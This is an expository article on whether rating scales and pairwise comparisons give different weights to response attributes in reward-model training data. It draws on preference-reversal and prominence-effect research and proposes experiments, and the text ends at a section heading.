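# How rating scales and pairwise choices weight response attributes in reward-learning data

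## Ratings, pairwise labels and the reward models trained on them

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. Developers of language models need one because people cannot judge every response a model produces during training. They collect a limited set of judgements, from people or from another language model standing in for people, and train the reward model to reproduce those judgements. They then use its scores in place of new judgements, either to pick the best of several candidate responses or as the signal in reinforcement learning, which shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

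An annotator may rate one response with a number or say which of two responses is better. The form of an answer is called the response format here, and the response mode in psychology. In studies of bets, job candidates and consumer goods over more than fifty years, psychologists have found that formats that should give the same answer often do not, partly because the format changes how much weight people give each feature of an option. It is much less settled whether this also happens when people or models judge AI responses, and whether reward models learn the effect.

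### What the annotator sees

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used both scalar ratings and pairwise labels. For a rating, the annotator saw an instruction and one response and scored the response from 1 to 7. For a pairwise label, the annotator saw the instruction with two responses and answered "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". The criteria for both formats were accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and the annotator's subjective judgement. A rating records how good the annotator thinks a response is, but the annotator has to decide what each number means. A pairwise label avoids that decision but doesn't record how much better the preferred response is.

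Unlike a simple choice between two responses, a graded comparison records how much better the annotator judged one to be. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 40,000 graded comparisons at NVIDIA. Annotators chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not choose a tie, but a separate option let them mark pairs where neither response was valid.

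Under NVIDIA's guidelines for that project, annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Each level had a written description, and annotators used checkboxes to mark faults such as incorrect information or a missed requirement. They justified the helpfulness score without mentioning the other response, and only then compared the two. The guidelines called for a gap of at least two helpfulness points when an annotator rated one response "much better" than the other. Within correctness, annotators were to prioritise instruction following, listed first, and factual accuracy, listed second. The labels therefore reflect NVIDIA's weighting as well as the annotators' own, and an annotator who followed the guidelines would give consistent answers in both formats, regardless of how the formats affect unguided judgement.

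### From labels to a reward model

With ratings, training is ordinary regression. Take N rated responses. Write xᵢ for the i-th prompt, yᵢ for the response to it, sᵢ for the rating that the annotator gave, and f(xᵢ, yᵢ) for the number that the reward model returns. The squared-error loss is

L(ratings) = (1/N) Σᵢ ( f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − sᵢ )²

where Σᵢ means the sum over all N responses. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this small. A prediction one point off adds 1 to the sum and a prediction two points off adds 4. Details vary: Bansal and colleagues rescaled the ratings to lie between 0 and 1 and squeezed the model's output into the same range. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained one model to predict five ratings at once, one per attribute, and another to predict helpfulness alone.

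A pairwise label contains no number to predict, so something has to connect scores to choices. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response that the annotator preferred, y⁻ the other one, and σ the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label it should have predicted:

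L(pair) = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. A pair's loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points lower.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes pairwise reward modeling as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. A raw score from a pairwise reward model therefore has no absolute meaning, whereas a score of 4 from a regression model trained on unscaled ratings predicts a rating of 4. Checking whether the two models disagree requires comparing how they order responses to the same prompt.

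Wang and colleagues tried two ways of adding the strength of a graded preference, m, to the formula, where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The first subtracts m from the score difference inside σ, so a stronger preference requires a wider gap. The second multiplies the whole loss by m, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Among models trained from scratch, the second version reached 92.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward models' accuracy, while the first version and the plain loss both reached 91.5%. HelpSteer3-Preference uses the second version.

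The pairwise loss requires a winner, so researchers generally discard ties, which can be a lot of data. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that, after very long texts are removed, ties make up about 26% of the annotations in MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair.

### Which formats current datasets use

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response and keeps ratings as supplementary data. But the format of the training file doesn't reliably show whether the annotator rated responses or compared them. For *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model judge scored each response independently, from 1 to 5, on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset stores a preferred and a rejected response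 for each prompt, so it looks pairwise even though the judgements were ratings. For the hypothesis, it counts as rating data, because any shift in weights would happen when the responses are judged, before anyone chooses a loss.

Human-annotated datasets vary more. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two that are built alike except for how users judged responses. In PRISM (2024), users scored every response from 1 to 100, so researchers can pair any two responses and estimate the margin between them. In Community Alignment (2025), users picked the best of four responses, which yields three pairs with the same winner and no order among the other three.

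*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to compare two responses side by side on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. It then tested models only on the "much better" judgements, because the slight preferences were inconsistent when participants repeated the comparisons three days later.

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge applies one at a time, are now used alongside these formats. *RightDiff* (2026) starts from public pairwise datasets and has a large language model write a rubric for each pair, give a verdict on each criterion and state a final preference. It discards any case where that preference contradicts the original label, so the remaining rubrics explain existing pairwise labels. The rubrics make the attributes explicit, but reaching one preference still requires weighing the separate verdicts against each other.

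### Attribute weights and a conflict pair

An attribute is any property of a response that can affect its evaluation, such as factual accuracy, instructions followed, length or tone. Its weight is how much a given change in it moves the overall judgement, relative to the other attributes. A linear score is the simplest way to write this down:

score(y) = w₁a₁(y) + w₂a₂(y) + … + wₖaₖ(y)

where a₁(y) to aₖ(y) are the amounts of each attribute in response y and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, estimated weights of this kind from people's numerical predictions. They fitted a linear regression with two attributes in standardised units and divided the first coefficient by the sum of the two. If that fraction changes when only the response format changes, the format has changed the weights.

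An attribute's weight depends on how the attribute is measured. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the weights in their ratings of AI responses. The two were unrelated when attributes were measured with proxies computed from the text (an average coefficient of 0.00). The coefficient rose to 0.85 when the measure was other participants' perceptions of how strong each model was on an attribute.

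Most pairs of responses provide little information about how attributes are weighted, because one response is at least as good on every attribute and wins under any weighting. The informative pairs are conflict pairs, in which each response is better on a different attribute. In an invented example, a user asks for a short account of the Apollo 11 mission and gives five formatting instructions: a title, exactly three bullet points, at most 80 words, no abbreviations, and a question at the end.

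- **Response A** gets every fact right but has no title and runs to 110 words, so it breaks two of the five instructions.
- **Response B** follows all five but states that Buzz Aldrin stayed in lunar orbit while the others landed. (It was Michael Collins.)

Score accuracy as 1 for a response without errors and 0 for one with an error, and instruction following as the share of instructions obeyed. Let w be the weight of accuracy and 1 − w the weight of instruction following. Then

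score(A) = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4w

score(B) = w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − w

With equal weights, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.5. If the weight on accuracy, w, is 0.2, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.8. The scores are equal at w = 2/7, or about 0.29. If an annotator chooses A over B but rates B higher, and if the linear score is right and the answers are free of noise, then the annotator's weight on accuracy was above 2/7 when choosing and below it when rating. Real judgements need not be linear, since one wrong drug dose can make a response unacceptable whatever its other merits.

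Conflict pairs are also the ones annotators might call ties. If they do, dropping ties before training removes some of the evidence about attribute weights.

### Procedure invariance and the classic bets

Standard theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking for a preference yield the same preference order, a requirement that *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) calls procedure invariance. An annotator who rates one response higher but chooses the other in a pairwise comparison violates this assumption.

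Methods for pooling ratings and pairwise labels tend to assume that both reflect a single utility. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) assigns each item one utility, which generates both its ratings and its comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) also fits one score to both formats, and identifies settings in which a mixture gives more accuracy than either format alone for the same budget. Mixing the formats is sensible if they share one utility, but if each weights response attributes differently, the pooled score blends two rankings and may match neither.

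The best-known failure of procedure invariance involves two bets. The first offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and the second offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16. As Slovic and colleagues recount, most people choose the first bet when offered both. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most name a higher price for the second. About half the participants in such experiments give prices that contradict their choices, and the pattern also appeared on the floor of a Las Vegas casino.

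In this form the second bet is worth about a dollar more on average ($4.89 against $3.89), so pricing it higher is not a mistake in itself. But the same people choose the first bet over it. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe the original 1971 bets, which also carried small losses of $1 on the first and $1.50 on the second. These losses bring the two averages within ten cents of each other.

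In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Slovic and Lichtenstein had people choose between the bets in each pair and later bid for each bet separately. The reversals were between choices and bids, and the experiment used no rating scale. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which applies this literature to AI training, cites it for the finding that people prefer one option in a direct choice but rate the other higher on a numerical scale.

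The slip matters because a bet's price and payoff are both in dollars, which may explain why payoffs weigh heavily in pricing, whereas a 1-to-7 rating doesn't share a unit with any attribute of the response. Separate evidence is needed to show that the result for prices also holds for ratings.

Slovic (1995) argued in *The construction of preference* that if different procedures order the same options differently, as in findings of this kind, it is unclear in what sense the preferences exist. This difficulty also affects the term "overweight". No format is known to reveal an annotator's true weights, so the term can only mean that an attribute gets more weight in one format than in another.

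### The hypothesis as three claims

Applied to reward-learning data, the hypothesis comes apart into three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

1. **Ratings overweight scale-compatible attributes.** An attribute that translates easily into the numbers of the response scale counts for more in a rating than in a choice.
2. **Choices overweight the most justifiable attribute.** The attribute that gives the annotator the best reason for preferring one response counts for more in a choice than in a rating.
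3. **Reward models trained on the two formats therefore disagree.** Each model learns the weights in its own data, and the two models order some responses differently.

For the Apollo pair, the first claim suggests that B will get a high rating, since "five out of five" is nearly a score already. The second suggests that annotators will choose A, because "the other one is wrong" is a short reason that is hard to rebut. Either prediction could be wrong. An annotator following the HelpSteer3 guidelines, which list instruction following first, could defend choosing B just as easily.

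Either of the first two claims could hold without the other. The third requires a difference in weights large enough to persist despite noise and training, and enough conflict pairs in the data to reveal it. The third could also be true for another reason, such as annotators seeing one response at a time when they rate and two when they choose. So a disagreement between two reward models would not alone confirm either psychological claim.

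## How a numeric scale can raise the weight of some attributes

Scale compatibility is the idea that an attribute gains weight when it fits the scale on which people answer. It comes from the study of controls and displays. Slovic and colleagues give the example of a stove with four burners in a square, which is easier to operate if the knobs are also in a square rather than a line. They suggested two reasons why judgement might work similarly. People have to convert an attribute that doesn't match the scale before they can use it, which takes effort and adds error, so the attribute may lose influence. The response scale may also direct attention, so that someone who has to name a dollar figure looks for dollar figures.

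### Predicting in dollars and predicting in ranks

For their main test, Slovic and colleagues gave 77 Stanford students a list of twelve well-known American companies. The list showed each company's 1986 market value in billions of dollars and its 1987 profit rank among the top hundred companies. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its 1987 rank by market value. Both groups had the same information and were predicting the same thing, since a company with a higher market value also has a better rank. The researchers offered a $75 prize for the most accurate predictions to encourage care.

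Three correlations are enough to compute the relative weight of dollar value, meaning its share of the two regression coefficients. Write r(D) for the correlation of the students' average predictions with the 1986 dollar values, r(P) for their correlation with the profit ranks, and r(DP) for the correlation between dollar values and profit ranks. (Reversing the ranks, so that higher is better, keeps everything positive.) The coefficients are

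b(D) = ( r(D) − r(P) × r(DP) ) / ( 1 − r(DP)² )

b(P) = ( r(P) − r(D) × r(DP) ) / ( 1 − r(DP)² )

The subtraction is there because valuable companies also tend to be profitable, so each attribute gets some of its correlation from the other. Across the twelve companies r(DP) is .494. For the students who predicted dollars, r(D) was .93 and r(P) was .77, which gives

b(D) = (.93 − .77 × .494) / (1 − .494²) = .550 / .756 = .73

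b(P) = (.77 − .93 × .494) / (1 − .494²) = .311 / .756 = .41

relative weight of dollar value = .73 / (.73 + .41) = .64

For the students who predicted ranks, r(D) was .74 and r(P) was .94. The coefficients are .36 and .76, so the relative weight of dollar value is .32. The same dollar figures had twice that weight when the answer was also in dollars.

These weights describe group averages and rely on the assumption that predictions rise in a straight line with each attribute. Slovic and colleagues therefore added a test that uses only the order of each student's predictions. They looked at 21 conflict pairs, in which one company had the higher dollar value and the other had the better profit rank. In these pairs, students who predicted dollars placed the company with the higher dollar value ahead 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students who predicted ranks.

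Chevron and Dow Chemical are one such pair. Chevron had the higher market value ($18.0 billion against $15.5 billion), and Dow had the better profit rank (16th against 26th). On average, students gave Chevron the higher dollar prediction ($21.3 billion against $20.5 billion) but Dow the better predicted rank (26th against 30th).

### Anchoring on the matching number

A second study, with course grades, found a smaller effect. At the University of Oregon, 258 people predicted how ten hypothetical students would do in History. They saw each student's letter grade in one other course and class rank in another, and predicted either a grade or a rank. The relative weight of the letter grade was .51 for people predicting grades and .40 for people predicting ranks. (The correlations printed in the chapter imply about .35 rather than .40, so the shift may be somewhat larger than reported.) In conflict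 pairs, people predicting grades gave the better prediction to the student with the better letter grade 58% of the time, compared with 42% for people predicting ranks.

Anchoring could produce this result. A person predicting a grade might start from the grade on the page and then adjust it for the class rank. People usually adjust too little, so the starting number has too much influence.

To test whether the effect depends on anchoring, Slovic and colleagues asked for a choice instead of a number. They showed 78 Stanford undergraduates 20 conflict pairs from the same list of students. Half the undergraduates picked the student who would get the higher grade in History, and half picked the one who would get the higher rank. The two questions are practically the same, but participants chose the student with the better grade 56% of the time when asked about grades and 49% when asked about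 rank. So matching units can have some effect even when there is no number to adjust. But the gap was 7 percentage points instead of 16, which suggests that much of the effect comes from having to produce a number. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different participants.

Anchoring may work partly through attention. In *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, Chapman and Johnson (1999) argued that an anchor brings to mind the features of an object that fit it. Someone deciding what a bus trip is worth may picture hard seats and diesel fumes after seeing a low number, or a luxury coach after seeing a high one. In their experiments, prompting people to think of features unlike the anchor reduced its influence. Prompting them to think of similar features had no effect, presumably because they were already doing so.

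Anchors also seem to work best within one scale. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment in which a number presented as the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its height but not of its width. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* lists two earlier failures to find anchoring across different units and tests whether it can occur. If such anchoring is rare, an annotator who notices that a response follows three of five instructions will be anchored by that number only if it looks like a score.

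### Where people look, and what happens without the money

Eye-tracking experiments give the attention route some support, at least for bets. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people who chose between bets and also priced each bet separately. They looked more often at the amount to win than at the probability when pricing (6.7 looks against 6.1), and more often at the probability when choosing (4.3 against 3.9). The differences are small, and where people looked might reflect the weights without causing them.

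*Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel, 2021) compared two ways of evaluating the same bets. Thirty people stated a selling price for each bet, and 29 others ranked the bets in groups of six. The ratio of looks at prizes to looks at probabilities was 1.42 for pricing and 0.73 for ranking. The riskier bet of a pair got the higher price 69% of the time but the better rank only 25%. Because pricing used money as well as requiring a number, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a number.

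Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Scale or Output Format*, tried to separate the effect of a monetary scale from the effect of the form of the answer. Their 53 participants saw pairs of delayed payments, a smaller one that came sooner and a larger one that came later. On different days, each participant chose the payment they preferred, bid an amount of money for each payment, and indicated which payment they would bid more on. The last task refers to money but doesn't require a number. Participants answered it much as they answered the plain choice, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the form of the answer, not the monetary scale, causes the preference reversal between choices and bids.

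But they had no task with a number that isn't money. Slovic and colleagues had already run one. In a study of delayed payments, they found the usual contradiction between choices and prices, and then repeated it with 184 new participants who rated how attractive each payment was, from 0 to 20, instead of pricing it. The two experiments together cover all four combinations:

| Task | Answer | In money? | Favoured the sooner payment, 1990 | Favoured the sooner payment, 2022 |
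|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the preferred payment | Pick one | No | 74–75% | 71% |
| Say which would get the higher bid | Pick one | Yes | not run | 70% |
| Rate attractiveness from 0 to 20 | Number | No | 76% | not run |
| Name a price or bid | Number | Yes | 25% | 47% |

Preferences shifted substantially only when people gave a number in the same unit as one of the attributes. Neither asking for a number nor asking about money was enough by itself to change them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it spans two laboratories and three decades, with different sums and delays, and the course-grade result suggests that a unit on its own can have a small effect. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that quality ratings behave like prices. A 1-to-7 score for an AI response has more in common with the attractiveness rating, which agreed with choice almost exactly.

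Rating a response involves no gamble, which is another reason for caution. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that in decisions without risk, simple scale compatibility was much weaker than the tendency of choices to favour the most important attribute.

### Which attributes of a response could match a 1-to-7 scale

Annotators who rate a text have to convert its attributes into quality points, and a point may not mean the same thing to each of them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compares ratings with pairwise labels for aesthetic judgements, individual annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a 1-to-5 scale. One annotator gave the extreme scores, 1 or 5, 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

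Slovic and colleagues say a scale can also match an attribute in direction (whether more of the attribute means a higher answer) or in the similarity of their numbers. They cite an experiment by Schkade and Johnson in which people set a pointer either to the price of a bet or to a rating out of 100. The riskier bet, with the larger prize, got the higher price, and the safer bet got the higher rating. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the range of the rating scale, since a probability also runs from 0 to 100. If this is right, a rating scale with no unit can still raise the weight of an attribute that has the same minimum and maximum. The attractiveness ratings of delayed payments may have shown no shift because neither dollars nor years have a natural maximum to match the scale's maximum of 20.

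Applying these criteria to AI responses is an inference, not a finding about annotators, but they suggest that the share of requirements met is the attribute most likely to gain weight. It has a minimum and a maximum, more of it is better, and it converts to a 1-to-7 rating with the formula rating = 1 + 6 × share. In the Apollo example, Response A follows three of five instructions and would get 4.6, while Response B follows all five and would get 7. An annotator who starts from those numbers would have to deduct 2.4 points for B's factual error to make the two ratings equal.

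A count of broken instructions fits a numeric scale nearly as well, and some annotators do keep one. They can easily subtract a point for each broken instruction. The fit gets worse as the list of instructions grows, because a response that breaks eight of twelve is already at the bottom of the scale.

Annotators can count factual errors too, which complicates the hypothesis. Ratings would favour instruction following or accuracy depending on which the annotator counts. But factual errors vary more in seriousness than broken instructions, and they are harder to count because the annotator has to check the facts. Counting also treats every fault as equally bad. If each fault loses one point, Response A (two broken instructions) gets 5 and Response B (one false statement about Buzz Aldrin) gets 6, no matter how serious the annotator thinks the false statement is.

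It is unclear whether scale compatibility applies to length. Length is the most obviously numerical attribute of a text, but 110 words does not clearly correspond to any rating from 1 to 7, and annotators may never see the word count. A longer answer also isn't always better, because it can be more complete or just padded. Where the prompt sets a limit, as in the Apollo example, length becomes a question of whether the response follows the instruction. So if ratings rewarded length more than choices do, that would be poor evidence for scale compatibility, since long answers might simply look thorough when there is no shorter one beside them.

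People easily form graded impressions of tone, such as "quite friendly" or "a bit cold". A 1-to-7 scale may suit these impressions as well as it suits a count, even though tone seems to fit the scale worst because it can't be counted. If annotators form a graded impression of how good or bad every attribute is, all attributes are about equally compatible with the scale, and the hypothesis predicts no shift in weights.

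### The circularity objection

The hypothesis risks explaining any result when analysts have this much freedom to decide which attributes match the scale. If ratings of the Apollo pair favour B, an analyst can say that the share of instructions followed is the compatible attribute, and if they favour A, that a single error is easy to subtract. Compatibility can't explain why an attribute gained weight if that gain is the only evidence that the attribute is compatible.

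Slovic and colleagues admitted that they had no independent way to measure compatibility, but argued that the concept is not circular as long as experimenters can manipulate it. They gave the example of a car's turn signal. Even without a general theory, people can see that moving the lever left for a left turn is more compatible than moving it right, and an experiment can test whether drivers do better with that design.

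The reply works well for dollars and ranks, where almost anyone would say in advance which attribute matches which answer, but less well for text, where people could reasonably disagree. For text, researchers would need to measure compatibility separately and commit to the result before collecting ratings. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay*, a paper covering 22 studies, suggests a way to do this. Its theory depends on how well an attribute predicts the market price of similar goods (floor area predicts rent well, but architectural style barely predicts it), and the researchers checked those correlations for all the attributes they used.

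For ratings, a separate group of people could see one attribute at a time, such as "follows three of five instructions" or "contains one minor error", and convert it into a score from 1 to 7. If they answer quickly and agree with each other, the attribute is compatible with the scale.

### Predictions that could fail

The simplest manipulation is to change the scale's label. One group rates responses from 1 to 7 for "quality" and another rates them from 1 to 7 for "requirements met". Scale compatibility predicts that instruction following will weigh more in the second group, so finding no shift would count against it. A shift would be only weak evidence for it, because the new label also changes the question. Quality and requirements met are different quantities, whereas dollars and rank both measure market value. Annotators may also interpret the same label differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect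 Genuine Preferences* points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

A cleaner test would keep the question the same and vary the number of instructions and the range of the scale. Annotators would rate overall quality from 0 to 5, for some prompts with five instructions and others with eight. "Four out of five" is already a score on that scale, while "six out of eight" has to be converted. If the hypothesis is right, instruction following should weigh more in the ratings for the five-instruction prompts. On a 0-to-8 scale, it should weigh more for the eight-instruction prompts. A general difference between short and long lists of instructions could not produce this reversal, because it would favor the same prompts on both scales.

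Researchers could also vary how they present the attribute, showing some annotators "3 of 5 instructions followed" next to the response and others the same information as a list of which instructions it followed. The number should increase the weight of instruction following more in ratings than in pairwise labels. An equal increase in both would only show that a displayed number attracts attention. *Six of One, Half Dozen of the Other* found that expressing an attribute in larger numbers changes its weight by itself, so showing "60%" to one group and "3 of 5" to another would mix that effect with the one being tested.

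Testing different remedies is a way to tell the proposed mechanisms apart. If the problem is that converting attributes into points takes effort, a written rule for every attribute (two points off for a minor factual error, one for a missed instruction) should bring ratings and choices closer together, provided that annotators use the same rule for both. If the problem is that the scale draws attention to some attributes, reminding annotators to look at the ones they tend to skip should help more. Slovic and colleagues doubted that careful instructions could remove the effect, because people seem hardly aware of it, and paying people to be careful had done little to reduce preference reversals.

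## Why a choice can favour the attribute that is easiest to defend

Someone choosing the better of two responses doesn't need to convert anything into points. When each response is better on a different attribute, the easiest approach is to decide which attribute is more important and choose the response that is better on it. This avoids working out how much of one attribute would make up for a lack of the other, and it gives the person a reason to defend the choice with. Psychologists have found that the more important attribute has more weight in choices than in matching, where people adjust one option until it is as good as another. They call this the prominence effect.

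### The engineer and the missing score

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people to imagine hiring a production engineer and told them that technical knowledge mattered more than human relations. A committee had given Candidate X 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, and Candidate Y 78 and 91. When people had to choose, 65% chose X, the technically stronger candidate.

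Other participants saw the same table with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the candidates equally suitable. Their answers imply a preference. Suppose Y's score for human relations is missing and someone writes 85. Y scores 91 in the choice version, which is more than this person thinks Y needs to equal X, so they should prefer Y. Someone who writes 95 should prefer X. By this measure, only 34% of the matching answers favoured X.

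The gap was wider for a problem about road safety in Israel, where traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year. One programme would reduce deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. The first programme would therefore prevent 70 more deaths for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per death. About 67% of people chose it, but only 4% of matching answers implied a preference for it. So two thirds of the choice group acted as if preventing a death was worth at least $614,000, while nearly everyone in the matching group answered as if it was worth less. Across six problems, people favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute in 62% of choices and 24% of matching answers.

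### Weights that depend on the format

Tversky and colleagues described these results with a contingent weighting model, in which the weights depend on the response format. Let a₁ be the amount of the more important attribute and a₂ the amount of the other. The value of an option under format f is

V(f) = α(f) × F(a₁) + β(f) × G(a₂)

F and G convert the amount of each attribute into value and stay the same whatever the format. Only the weights α and β change. Multiplying both weights by the same number changes no preference, so what matters is their ratio. The prominence effect is then

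α(choice) / β(choice) > α(matching) / β(matching)

In the Apollo pair, we treat accuracy as the more important attribute. Response A is better than Response B if α + 0.6β is greater than β, which requires α/β to be above 0.4 (equivalent to the earlier threshold weight of 2/7). Suppose an annotator is asked how many of the five instructions B would have to follow, despite its factual error, to be exactly as good as A. If the annotator answers four, then α + 0.6β = 0.8β, so α/β is 0.2. B follows all five, so this annotator should prefer B. If the same annotator chooses A, the choice implies a ratio above 0.4, more than twice the ratio implied by the earlier answer.

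The model allows each format to have its own ratio, so, like scale compatibility, it could explain any result. Researchers can avoid this problem by predicting in advance which format will have the larger ratio, or by requiring one ratio to fit many pairs.

Tversky and colleagues attributed the greater weight of the more important attribute in choice than in matching to the kind of answer each task requires. A choice only requires an order, so people can use a simple rule such as taking whichever option is better on the more important attribute. Matching requires a number, which people can only produce by weighing a difference on one attribute against a difference on another. Later researchers called this explanation strategy compatibility. A rating is also a number, so if the explanation is complete, ratings should give the more important attribute much less weight than choices do.

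### Where ratings fall

The famous comparison was between choice and matching, and no participants rated the candidates. Neither scalar ratings nor pairwise labels involve matching, so the gap between 62% and 24% can't be assumed to apply to AI responses.

In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993), Fischer and Hawkins compared several response formats using pairs of options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. People were more likely to favour the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose between the two, or judged how strongly they preferred one, than when they adjusted one option to match the other in value or named an equivalent amount of money. Ratings fell in between. Fischer and Hawkins took this as support for strategy compatibility, the idea that qualitative tasks lead people to favour the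 option that is better on the most important attribute more often than quantitative tasks do.

*Preference Judgments and Choice* (Montgomery, Gärling and colleagues, 1990) reports the experiment closest to a comparison of ratings with pairwise labels. The researchers used ten students' answers on a matching task to build pairs of options that should be equally attractive. Of 80 other students, 39 chose between the options in each pair, 20 rated both options from 0 to 100 on one page, and 21 rated them on separate pages with seven other pages in between. The researchers scored each result 1 if the option that was better on the more important attribute won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 if the two ratings were equal. Across the seven problems that worked as planned, the average score was .70 for choices, .60 for ratings on one page and .53 for ratings on separate pages. Choices differed clearly from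 ratings on separate pages, but their difference from ratings on one page just missed the usual threshold for significance.

Two equal ratings count as half a win, which pulls the average towards .50, but people who had to choose could not give a tie. If half the pairs rated on one page had received equal ratings, ties alone could explain the gap between .70 and .60. Ties are much less likely to explain the result for separate ratings, since 85% of those pairs would have to be tied.

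Montgomery, Selart and colleagues (1994), in *The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy*, found almost no gap between ratings and choices. They suspected that people who rate two options side by side are in effect choosing between them, so they added two weaker options to each problem to discourage this. Seventy-two students either chose one of the four options or rated all four from 0 to 100. The option that was better on the prominent attribute was rated highest in 64% of problems and chosen in 65%, averaged over three groups in each format. In a follow-up, 24 more students rated only the two main options. The option that was better on the prominent attribute was rated higher 79% of the time when the two appeared together and 71% when they appeared one after the other, a difference too small to be reliable with twelve students in each group.

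| Experiment | Choice | Ratings, side by side | Ratings, one at a time | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and colleagues, 1988 | 62% | not run | not run | 24% |
| Montgomery and colleagues, 1990 | 70% | 60% | 53% | 50% by design |
| Montgomery and colleagues, 1994, four options | 65% | 64% | not run | equal by design |
| Montgomery and colleagues, 1994, follow-up | not run | 79% | 71% | equal by design |

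The options were set equal using a small group's matching answers, so prominence in ratings here means any preference, relative to those answers, for the option that is better on the prominent attribute. If that group undervalued the prominent attribute, both ratings and choices would seem to favour it. The comparison between ratings and choices doesn't have this problem, because both used the same options.

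The two Montgomery experiments also differ in what participants did first. In 1990, everyone scored each attribute value separately, from −6 to +6, before judging the options. Montgomery and colleagues suggested in 1994 that this task may weaken the prominence effect by making people attend to the less important attribute. The 1990 choices still favoured the prominent attribute, but the separate ratings of the options hardly did. The task might matter for AI data too, since annotators under the HelpSteer3 guidelines also score attributes one by one.

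Later work from the same Swedish researchers mostly supports the smaller gap. *Violations of procedure invariance in preference measurement* (1994) reports prominence in choices between two options, in ratings of single options and in decisions to accept a single option, which resemble a thumbs-up on one response. In *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice*, Selart (1994) reports that choices between options showed more prominence than ratings did when problems were less personal to the participants, and less when they were personal. Annotators usually judge answers to somebody else's question, so the less personal problems may better represent their work. But none of the explanations the researchers were testing had predicted this pattern, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

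The Swedish group divided the tasks differently from Fischer and Hawkins, separating matching from choice and rating. In matching, a person has to supply a missing difference, and so has to weigh it against the other one. People who choose or rate see both differences and can ignore one. In *Compatibility and the use of information processing strategies* (Selart, Gärling and Montgomery, 1998), participants who thought aloud made fewer comparisons between attribute values when choosing, accepting or rating than when matching.

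Ratings should differ noticeably from pairwise labels if what matters is whether the answer is a number, but the two should nearly agree if what matters is whether the task forces a trade-off. The 1994 results favour the trade-off explanation, while Fischer and Hawkins's ratings fall in between. For options as closely matched as these, it is reasonable to expect a gap between zero and the 17 points found in 1990. The gap should be smaller across all pairs of AI responses, since most are not conflict pairs.

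### Graded comparisons

The evidence suggests that a graded comparison should weight attributes as a pairwise choice does, even though it also records degree, as a rating does. In Fischer and Hawkins's experiments, judgements of strength of preference followed the same pattern as choices.

*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give the prominent attribute more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. Three studies supported this hypothesis and extended the effect to other methods, including one in which people compare differences between options and one that reaches a matching value through a series of choices. Annotators are telling responses apart whether they only pick the better one or also mark it as "slightly better" or "much better". If the hypothesis is right, adding degrees of preference to a pairwise label won't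 bring its attribute weights closer to those of ratings.

The wording of a graded comparison could still matter. Yamagishi and Miyamoto found that people can report a different strength of preference when asked how much better one option is than when asked how much worse the other is. They proposed that the wording shifts attention between desirable and undesirable features. For the Apollo pair, "how much worse is B?" might draw attention to the false statement about Buzz Aldrin, and "how much better is A?" to the accuracy of the rest. All six options in HelpSteer3 use "better", so any such effect would be constant within that dataset but not across datasets with different wording.

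### Important or merely defensible

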